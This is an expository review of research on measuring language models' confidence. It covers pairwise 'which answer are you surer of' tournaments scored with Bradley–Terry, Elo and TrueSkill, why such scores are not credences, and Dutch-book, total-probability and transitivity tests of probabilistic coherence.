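Suppes expected people to be able to compare likelihoods directly, but not to put numbers on them. Some researchers suspect the same of language models, whose confidence ratings are often coarse. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave half of its answers across 12 sets of questions a rating of 0.9. A user cannot tell which of these equally rated answers to check first. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore asked models which of their answers they were surer of, a method they call relative confidence estimation.

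### A tournament of answers

They used 14 multiple-choice tests, including graduate-level science, medicine, law, abstract algebra and commonsense reasoning, with 250 questions from each. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2023 or 2024. The procedure for each test had four steps:

1. The model answers every question.
2. The researchers pair each question with 15 others, picked at random from the same test.
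3. For each pair, the model receives both questions with its own answers and the prompt "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" It has to name one.
4. A ranking algorithm treats the questions as players and the choices as match results, and gives each question a score.

This makes 3,750 comparisons per test, out of 31,125 possible pairs.

The researchers compared this method with two kinds of rating. In direct rating, the model gives an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In self-consistency, the model does this 15 times with some randomness, and a formula combines the results into one answer and one score. Self-consistency therefore needs about as many calls to the model as the tournament does.

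Their main measure is based on the idea that a model could decline to answer the questions it is least sure of. Let A(c) be its accuracy on the fraction c of questions with the highest scores. The selective-classification AUC is the area under A(c) as c goes from 0 to 1, which is roughly the average accuracy over all cut-offs. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. If the wrong answer has the lowest score, accuracy on the top one, two, three and four questions is 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, and the average is 0.94. If the wrong answer has the highest score, the average is 0.48.

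This measure also goes up when a model gets more questions right. A second measure, AUROC, depends less directly on accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both measures use only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves them unchanged.

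### Results for the five models

On average across all models and tests, comparisons raised the selective AUC by 3.5 percentage points over direct ratings and by 1.7 points over self-consistency. The table gives the averages for each model, using whichever ranking algorithm did best.

| Model | Selective AUC: direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons | AUROC: direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons |
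|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons beat direct ratings for every model on both measures. Their advantage over self-consistency is less reliable. On selective AUC, comparisons beat self-consistency for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where self-consistency leads by 0.1 points. On AUROC, self-consistency leads for three of the five models. Comparisons have the higher average only because of Llama, without which self-consistency would lead by about half a point.

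Llama's figures also suggest that selective AUC depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the confidence scores rank them. Self-consistency raised Llama's AUROC by 20 points but its selective AUC by only about one, probably because self-consistency changes the answers as well as the scores, and Llama's combined answers were less accurate. Part of the tournament's 4.9-point lead may therefore come from better answers rather than better ranking.

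The best method also depended on the subject of the test. For Llama, comparisons did best on all seven science and mathematics tests. In college chemistry, they scored 0.751, compared with 0.585 for direct ratings. Self-consistency did best on all three commonsense tests.

Shrivastava and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason before choosing. This lowered its selective AUC slightly, from 0.872 to 0.868, and the model sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers. When they left out the answers and asked which question was more difficult, the AUC fell to 0.819, not far below the 0.840 for direct ratings. A good part of the ordering may therefore reflect how hard the questions look rather than how sure the model is of its answers.

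Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, give another reason to suspect this. They asked 20 frontier models for yes-or-no judgments of confidence on six benchmarks. When the models retrieved facts, they largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how easy a question had to be before they declared confidence. Once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which all models agreed, confidence no longer tracked performance. An ordering that came mostly from shared difficulty could still help decide which answers to check, but it would reveal little about what one model itself believes.

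### Tests where comparisons helped less

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, tried comparisons on a different task and found no benefit. Each item was a short passage with a hypothesis, such as a description of a man standing in a doorway and the claim that he is walking into a room. People had already estimated how probable each hypothesis was given its passage. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, judged which of two items had the more probable hypothesis. Wang and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted a draw if its choice changed.

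The choices matched the human ordering about 76% of the time, but the final ranking correlated less well with the human estimates than the models' direct ratings did (0.642 against 0.687 for one model, and 0.699 against 0.741 for the other). Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise from comparing unrelated passages. They also point out that a model has to reason through both passages before it can compare them, so a comparison takes about as much reasoning as a rating.

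The two experiments differed in method as well as results. Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether models could pick out their own correct answers, while Wang and colleagues tested how well models agreed with human estimates. Wang and colleagues also used reasoning models and asked for ratings "as fine-grained as possible", which may have removed much of the coarseness that comparisons are meant to overcome. Unrelated questions cannot be the whole explanation, because questions within a chemistry test are often unrelated too.

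Comparisons between related claims look more promising. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to estimate probabilities, they added examples that showed only which of several continuations of the same text was more plausible, or whether new information strengthened or weakened a hypothesis. Accuracy at choosing the right continuation rose from 75.5% to 95.7%. This large gain is unsurprising because the training examples included this kind of task, but accuracy also rose from 73.3% to 89.8% on a structured reasoning test that they did not include. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports a similar advantage without training. For small Llama models, putting a claim and its opposite into one multiple-choice question worked better overall than asking about each separately or requesting ratings from 0 to 10.

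*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) is the closest later test of the original idea. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence in single answers, and separately to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. They did not combine the choices into scores. For pairs where the model got one question right and the other wrong, the comparison column shows how often it chose the one it got right. This can be interpreted in the same way as the AUROC of the ratings.

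| Test | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four tests and worse on two. On TruthfulQA they fell below chance, though the ratings did not, perhaps because a model would be confident in popular misconceptions. The comparisons had a small advantage because Steyvers and colleagues left out pairs of questions on which the model's repeated answers were equally consistent. But the model had to choose before it wrote its answers, which probably made the task harder than in Shrivastava and colleagues' version.

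Steyvers and colleagues then trained models on one task and tested them on the other. For the comparison task, they sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to choose the question on which its answers agreed more often. On three new tests, this training improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons by about 5 points but did not improve its ratings. Training the model to give better ratings improved its ratings but not its comparisons. Results for Llama 3.1 70B were broadly similar.

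If a model used one internal degree of confidence for both tasks, one might expect training on either to help with both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the two skills are separate routines rather than expressions of a single signal. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because training may change how a model turns an internal signal into words without changing the signal. For instance, a model could learn to use the full range of numbers without getting better at choosing between two questions. Training on both tasks together improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons on new tests, but Llama's were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

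### Are newer models' ratings still coarse?

The case for comparisons depends partly on how bad the ratings are. The original experiment used models that are now old, but newer models still give poor ratings on some tasks.

On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.69 for four small, fast models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models also struggled with the unusual task of judging an author's age in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of under 6, and were slightly higher when it was wrong. Claude Fable 5's ratings were nearly as tightly clustered, around 68, and were only weakly related to whether it was right. Comparisons could still help on tasks like these, but these experiments tested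 only ratings.

### From choices to scores

The simplest way to score the tournament is to count each question's wins. This is unfair when some questions happen to meet harder opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each item i a score θᵢ and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, a computer maximizes the log-likelihood, which adds up one term for each comparison between a winner w and a loser l:

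ℓ(θ) = Σ ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_w − θ_l)))].

Suppose a model chooses A over B 8 times in 10. If p is the probability of choosing A, the likelihood is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101.39 and 100, because the likelihood depends only on the difference between them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero.

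The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 8 times in 10 and B beats C 8 times in 10, the odds of A beating C should be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If A beats C only 8 times in 10, no scores fit all three results, and the best-fitting scores predict about 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C.

The Elo system, familiar from chess, updates the scores after each match instead of fitting them all together. In Shrivastava and colleagues' version, every question starts at 1,000. If the winner has score S_w and the loser S_l, the predicted probability of that result was

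P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_l − S_w)/K)),

and the update is

S_w ← S_w + K(1 − P), S_l ← S_l − K(1 − P).

Elo ratings change more after an upset than after an expected win. With the default K of 400, a first win over an equal opponent takes the winner to 1,200 and the loser to 800. The winner then has a predicted probability of 0.91 of winning again, which would add only 36 points. If the loser wins the second match instead, it gains 364 points and reaches 1,164, while its rival falls to 836. Bradley–Terry would rate the two equally because each has one win, but Elo rates the more recent winner higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Elo as taking small, noisy steps towards the same kind of fit as Bradley–Terry, and recommends Bradley–Terry when all the results are available.

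TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to rank players in games, stores a mean for each item as the current estimate of its strength and a standard deviation as the uncertainty in that estimate. Each result moves the means, and the standard deviations shrink as results accumulate.

In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment, the choice of algorithm made little difference. TrueSkill did best for three models, Bradley–Terry for Gemini and Elo for GPT-4o. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Adian Liusie and colleagues found that simply counting wins did almost as well as Bradley–Terry when they compared every pair, and slightly worse when they compared only some.

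All of these methods produce a ranking even from inconsistent choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking is therefore no evidence that the choices were transitive, which has to be tested separately. It is also no evidence of coherent credences, because any ranking of logically unrelated propositions fits some probability function.

### Why the scores are not credences

A Bradley–Terry score measures how reliably one item beats others, which need not match how much more confident the model is in it. A judge with credences of 0.51 in A and 0.50 in B that never makes a mistake in comparing them will choose A every time. The likelihood of these choices keeps rising as A's score moves further above B's, so the fitted gap grows without limit although the credences barely differ. Another judge might have credences of 0.99 in A and 0.50 in B but compare them so erratically that it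 picks A only 6 times in 10. Its fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Researchers keep the scores from growing without limit by penalizing large ones. Shrivastava and colleagues subtract (λ/2)Σθᵢ² from the log-likelihood, with λ = 0.01 by default. If only two items are compared, ten straight wins for one of them give a gap of about 5.8, and a hundred give a gap of about 7.8. The gap therefore depends on the penalty and the number of comparisons, which are both unrelated to the judge's credences.

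The assumed form of the noise matters too. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry with Louis Thurstone's older model, in which each item's strength varies from moment to moment according to a normal distribution. If A beats B and B beats C 8 times in 10, Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts that A beats C about 95% of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 94%. That difference is hard to detect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes an assumption with a larger effect, that a language model sometimes picks at random. If it does so in a fifth of comparisons, an overall win rate of 80% implies a rate of 87.5% in the rest, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.8. The gap between the items is then ln 7, or 1.95, instead of ln 4, or 1.39.

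Some researchers use the probabilities that a model assigns to the two choices, rather than the choices themselves. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls this soft Bradley–Terry, and first corrects the probabilities for any bias towards an item because of its position in the prompt. One call to the model can then provide as much information as many repeated choices. But an output probability of 0.8 for "question 1" measures how likely the model is to choose question 1, not how much surer it is of that answer. A model with credences of 0.51 and 0.50 in its two answers could give "question 1" any probability above one half.

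The last step in the tournament is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the range. The answer the model is least sure of always gets 0, and the one it is surest of gets 1. On an easy test, an answer in which the model has a credence of 0.9 might get 0, and on a hard one, an answer with a credence of 0.4 might get 1.

The scaled scores between 0 and 1 also depend on a convention. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 1.39, 0 and −1.39. Min-max scaling these scores gives B 0.5. But Shrivastava and colleagues' Bradley–Terry program first converts each score θ to a strength e^θ, which makes the three numbers 4, 1 and 0.25, so B gets 0.2. This doesn't affect their results, because their measures depend only on the order of the scores, but it does matter if someone treats the scaled scores as probabilities.

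*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) examines whether models overrate themselves most where they are least competent, using multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3. The models compared each question with five random others and said which answer they were surer of. The researchers averaged the scaled Elo or TrueSkill scores from these comparisons to get a model's "perceived performance", then subtracted its accuracy to measure overconfidence. Weak models were overconfident, while the strongest seemed to become underconfident.

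The scale alone could produce much of that pattern. In Elo, the winner gains the same number of points that the loser gives up, so a model's average score stays at 1,000 however capable it is. If the scores spread evenly around that average, the scaled average is 0.5. A model that gets 30% of questions right will then look overconfident by 20 points, and one that gets 80% right will look underconfident by 30. Ordinary confidence ratings have no fixed average, and the weaker models were overconfident on those too, so their overconfidence may well be real. But the relative scores add little support for it and give no good reason to think that strong models are underconfident.

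### What would turn the scores into probabilities

Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted probabilities from their TrueSkill rankings. They divided each hypothesis's mean by its standard deviation and applied the softmax function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. That would be appropriate if exactly one of the hypotheses were true. For a hundred unrelated hypotheses, it forces the average probability down to 0.01, however plausible they are.

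One sound way to convert scores into probabilities is to use labelled outcomes. If 80% of the answers with scores in some range are correct, a researcher can map that range to 0.8. This figure is a forecast of how often such answers are right, and it may differ from the model's own credence.

A researcher could instead assume a noise model that ties choices to credences. Write L(c) for the log-odds of a credence c, which is ln[c/(1 − c)], and suppose that the model's choices follow Bradley–Terry with

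θᵢ − θⱼ = k[L(cᵢ) − L(cⱼ)]

for some constant k. If the model beats a coin toss with its answer to a question 8 times in 10, and its credence in heads is 0.5, then its credence in the answer is 0.80 if k is 1. But it is 0.67 if k is 2, and 0.94 if k is one half. The choices do not determine k.

There is one natural story on which k is 1. Suppose the two propositions are independent and the judge chooses each as often as it expects that one to be true, given that exactly one of them is. With credences of 0.8 and 0.5, it chooses the first with probability

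(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

However, a judge that maximizes its accuracy would always choose the likelier proposition, which brings back the problem of the unlimited gap. Wang and colleagues did find that GPT-4o's comparisons became more accurate and less uncertain as the difference between the human probability estimates grew. So the noise is somehow related to differences in probability, but this does not establish the value of k, or even that the relation has this form.

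Reference events avoid the need for a noise model. A researcher could enter lottery draws into the tournament along with the model's answers. Each draw would be from 100 tickets, which the model would have to consider equally likely. If an answer ranked between a draw with 70 winning tickets and one with 80, the model's credence in it would lie between 0.70 and 0.80. This method uses only the order, so it would benefit from a judge that never makes a mistake, which would be a problem for a noise model. A contradiction and a tautology could likewise mark 0 and 1, which min-max scaling assigns to the lowest- and highest-ranked answers. The method still assumes that the model can compare a lottery with its answer to a chemistry question as reliably as it compares its answers to two chemistry questions.

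## Consistency tests on the judgments models state

Consistency tests use propositions that constrain one another, such as a claim and its negation, because a model can rank its answers to unrelated questions in any order without contradicting itself. The tester does not need to know which propositions are true, so the tests also work for forecasts.

### What a test can show without the answers

The basic result for stated probabilities is another theorem of de Finetti's, which says that a set of numbers fits some probability function exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against them at the stated odds. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that because this condition is both necessary and sufficient, a list of numbers that passes cannot fail any further coherence test on the same list.

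*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure incoherence. A linear program finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. That profit is also the distance from the model's numbers to the nearest coherent list, so a profit of 0.01 means that the numbers can be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.01.

In one example, a model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. If bets paying one dollar were priced at these probabilities, someone who bought a third of a bet on each narrow range and sold a third of a bet on the wide range would gain about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

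These numbers are still in a sensible order, and only their sizes are wrong. Probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.80 would rank the three ranges in the same way and add up correctly. The order would have been wrong if the model had given 0.45 to a narrow range and 0.40 to a wide range that contains it, and no monotone transformation could fix that.

A forecast can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail either because its underlying beliefs violate the axioms or because the numbers it reports do not convey those beliefs faithfully.

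### Errors of order and errors of quantity

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for both kinds of error in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the systems had to say in separate calls how likely it was that the label applied, that it did not apply, and that one of the other two applied.

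When exactly one of three labels is correct, label A should never be more probable than "A or B" or than "not B". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks. Qwen, whose probabilities were measured from those it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, did so in 14.5%. The probabilities for the three labels should also add up to 1, and errors here were much more common. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's added up to 0.71 on average. Some of this difference between the two kinds of test comes from the tests themselves, because an error changes which of two probabilities is higher only if it is larger than the gap between them.

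Recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy, the best-known error in ranking probabilities. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in forecasts, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

But success on this kind of question can depend on the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked Jev directly which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation or that she had the occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 trials with the original wording and wrong in all 500 with an edited one. Reversing the order of the two options did not change its choices. The original wording closely resembles the famous question about Linda the bank teller, so Jev may have learned the answer to that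 question rather than the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

Andrews and Sarkar's measure covers both kinds of error. They asked 15 models about 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores (here the average squared error, so lower is better) between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold, so a coherence score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

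### From GPT-4 to recent models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and checked identities including these:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

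The models' judgments were often incoherent, in much the same way as people's. The errors were larger for identities like the second, which has more plus signs than minus signs. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation on which a coherent probability lies behind each incoherent answer. The judge imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the result with a prior expectation centred on one half. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the prior, the average answer is

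Nθ/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the three causes of the power cut would produce average answers of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.30, and a credence of 0.60 in "B or C" would produce 0.58. The order is unchanged, but the answers for B and C add up to 0.68 rather than 0.58. If this account is right, a model's average answers preserve the order of its credences but distort their values. The pattern alone is weak evidence for the account, because a judge who answered 0.5 to everything would produce similar errors.

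Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the pattern was inherent in models that predict the next token, but later results do not support this. A pull towards one half would make the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels add up to more than 1. Jev's probabilities do add up to more than 1, but Qwen's first-word probabilities add up to well under 1.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, applied several standard ways of measuring uncertainty to claims whose truth was indeterminate. They concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently. That conclusion is now too broad. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, and some newer models do well on harder tests.

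### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models one of these harder tests. Suppose that exactly one of several possibilities z is true. The law of total probability says that

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z).

The probability of X is the average of its probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Potash's models had to infer the possibilities from a set of records.

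One item concerns whether a textile plant will close. Each news source is either careful, and right 85% of the time, or careless, and right 55% of the time. The model sees the sources' track records and their current reports. In separate calls, it then estimates five probabilities: that the plant will close, that a particular newspaper is careful, that the newspaper is careless, and that the plant will close in each of these two cases. The correct answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.742, 0.114 and 0.374. They satisfy the law because

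0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Other items concern a machine with one of three faults, or a claim made up of several smaller claims, each reported by sources of varying reliability. A fourth group concerns what would happen if someone imposed a treatment, given a table of past cases. Some items give every probability, and others use only words such as "usually".

Potash measured incoherence as the gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the probability its other answers imply. If a model gave the plant a 0.25 chance of closing and answered the other questions correctly, the gap would be 0.28. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

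| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent part (log-odds, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
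| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The last column estimates the gap that remains after removing variation between wordings, using a subset of items that Potash asked in three wordings. Because it is a root mean square, a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as happened with DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap in log-odds, but GLM's errors mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's tend to persist. The intervals are wide because this analysis used only 83 cases.

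All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the synthetic items that gave every number. The largest gaps were on compound claims described in words, where Gemini averaged 0.64 and Haiku 0.80. The errors had no common direction. Haiku's direct answers tended to be too high relative to its other answers, and Gemini's tended to be too low. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

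Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). This is partly automatic, because two conflicting figures cannot both be right, but a gap can still help identify an unreliable answer before anyone knows the truth.

The law also constrains the order of the probabilities, because a weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest of the numbers averaged. The plant's chance of closing therefore has to be between 0.114 and 0.374. An answer of 0.25 falls in this range but is still the wrong number. Potash's measure does not separate errors of order from errors of quantity, and gaps of a few percentage points could easily leave the order intact.

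### Stated answers and next-token probabilities

A language model can express a probability by writing a number, or a researcher can read one from the model's probabilities for the next token. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared the two in 12 open-weight models. To get a stated answer, they asked a multiple-choice question, such as one about the chance that a fair die lands on 2. To get what they call a "revealed belief", they gave the model a text ending "The die lands on face" and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

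The larger models usually stated the right answer for a single die, but their next-token probabilities favoured face 1. These probabilities also favoured A when the text described a random choice between lettered options. They did better when the text included information about the result. For instance, when the text specified that the result was even, the next-token probabilities for odd numbers were almost zero, while many of the stated answers were wrong.

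"Revealed belief" is a questionable name for these predictions about text, because the numbers people write for die rolls may not be as evenly distributed as real rolls. The mismatch between the two measurements therefore doesn't show that the model believes the die is biased.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a measure closer to belief. They ask the model whether a proposition p is true and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree (a) or disagree (d). The model's credence in p is then

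a / (a + d).

Dividing by a + d leaves out evasive replies. In practice, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation, and Li and colleagues' first-word measure is of this kind. For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 to the claim that it did not. The order makes sense, but the two probabilities sum to 0.53 rather than 1.

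Li and colleagues also asked Qwen to write its probabilities down. The average error for a claim and its negation fell from 0.293 with the first-word method to 0.122 with the written one. The first-word probabilities were too low on average, while the written ones were slightly too high. Qwen rejected both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 cases under the first-word method, compared with 10 under the written method. The written numbers were coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

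At least one of the two methods therefore mismeasures whatever credences Qwen has. Hofweber and colleagues would treat the first-word result as evidence against the model's rationality, because their definition of credence does not require coherence. But the written answers fit the axioms better, which is some reason to think the incoherence comes from the first-word method instead.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

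When a model only compares items, there are no sums to check, and researchers usually test for transitivity instead. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they state the condition in terms of probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that the model chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A, C) ≥ 1/2.

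Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles. Across 300 combinations of model, set of gambles and question format, they found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11, all involving models fine-tuned for chat. Weak transitivity is lenient because it only requires choices to agree with a ranking half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also uses a version that requires 90% agreement.

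*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies a different test. Suppose that every item has a single score, and that P(A, B), the probability of choosing A over B, rises with A's score minus B's. Bradley–Terry scores work this way, as do scores with any other increasing function. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other gaps, so P(A, C) must be at least as large as both P(A, B) and P(B, C). *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this strong stochastic transitivity. Choice rates of 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C pass the weak test but fail the strong one.

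Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, their judgments were more inconsistent than a single score per item could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The study suggests that each model switches between several internally consistent rankings.

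That conclusion assumes that every item's score is equally noisy. Suppose A's score is 0.6 above B's on average, and B's is 0.6 above C's. The scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 2 for C, perhaps because the model knows little about C. A then scores higher than B 80% of the time, B scores higher than C 61% of the time, and A scores higher than C only 72% of the time. These rates fail the strong test even though there is just one ranking.

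How far these results apply to belief depends on the question. The tasks about jokes and accidents elicit preferences, and the two factual tasks elicit judgments about which of two quantities is larger, rather than which of two claims is likelier. A model can give cyclic answers about which quantity is larger even if its credences are coherent. Suppose it assigns probability 1/3 to each of three population rankings of cities, from largest to smallest, ABC, BCA and CAB. It is then 2/3 confident that A is larger than B, that B is larger than C, and that C is larger than A. If it always gives the likelier answer, its answers will form a cycle.

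For questions like this, if choice rates are credences, the appropriate test is one that Song and colleagues use for mixtures of rankings:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The judgments about the three cities pass the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The several rankings inferred for cities and isotopes may therefore partly reflect ordinary uncertainty. By contrast, no probability function fits answers that rate claim A more likely than B, B more likely than C, and C more likely than A.

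### A missing test of quasi-additivity

No published study seems to have tested models' comparative judgments of likelihood directly against quasi-additivity. Direct conjunction tests such as the one on Jev check only one consequence of quasi-additivity. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether models recognise valid inferences, such as the one from "probably A and B" to "probably A", which concerns their understanding of the word "probably" rather than their own judgments of what is likely.

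The missing test of the additivity axiom would be simple. A tester would ask a model whether A or B is more likely and, in a separate call, whether "A or C" or "B or C" is more likely, where C is incompatible with both A and B. If the model switched between the option containing A and the option containing B more often than it does when the same question is repeated, it would be violating the axiom. Li and colleagues' questions about single labels and pairs of labels would already allow a similar check on orderings derived from numbers. With five or more possibilities, the tester would also need the linear program for finite cancellation.

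### Do norms of coherence apply to models?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are subject to norms of rationality, as people are, or are what they call arational, like toasters. Only something subject to these norms can be irrational, as a person with contradictory beliefs is. The researchers grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but they ask whether any of these states are beliefs, which are defective if they are false.

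They argue that a model with only pre-training generally has no beliefs in this sense. Its states are supposed to help predict text, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text well. The text also contradicts itself, so there is no reason to require a model of it to be coherent. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

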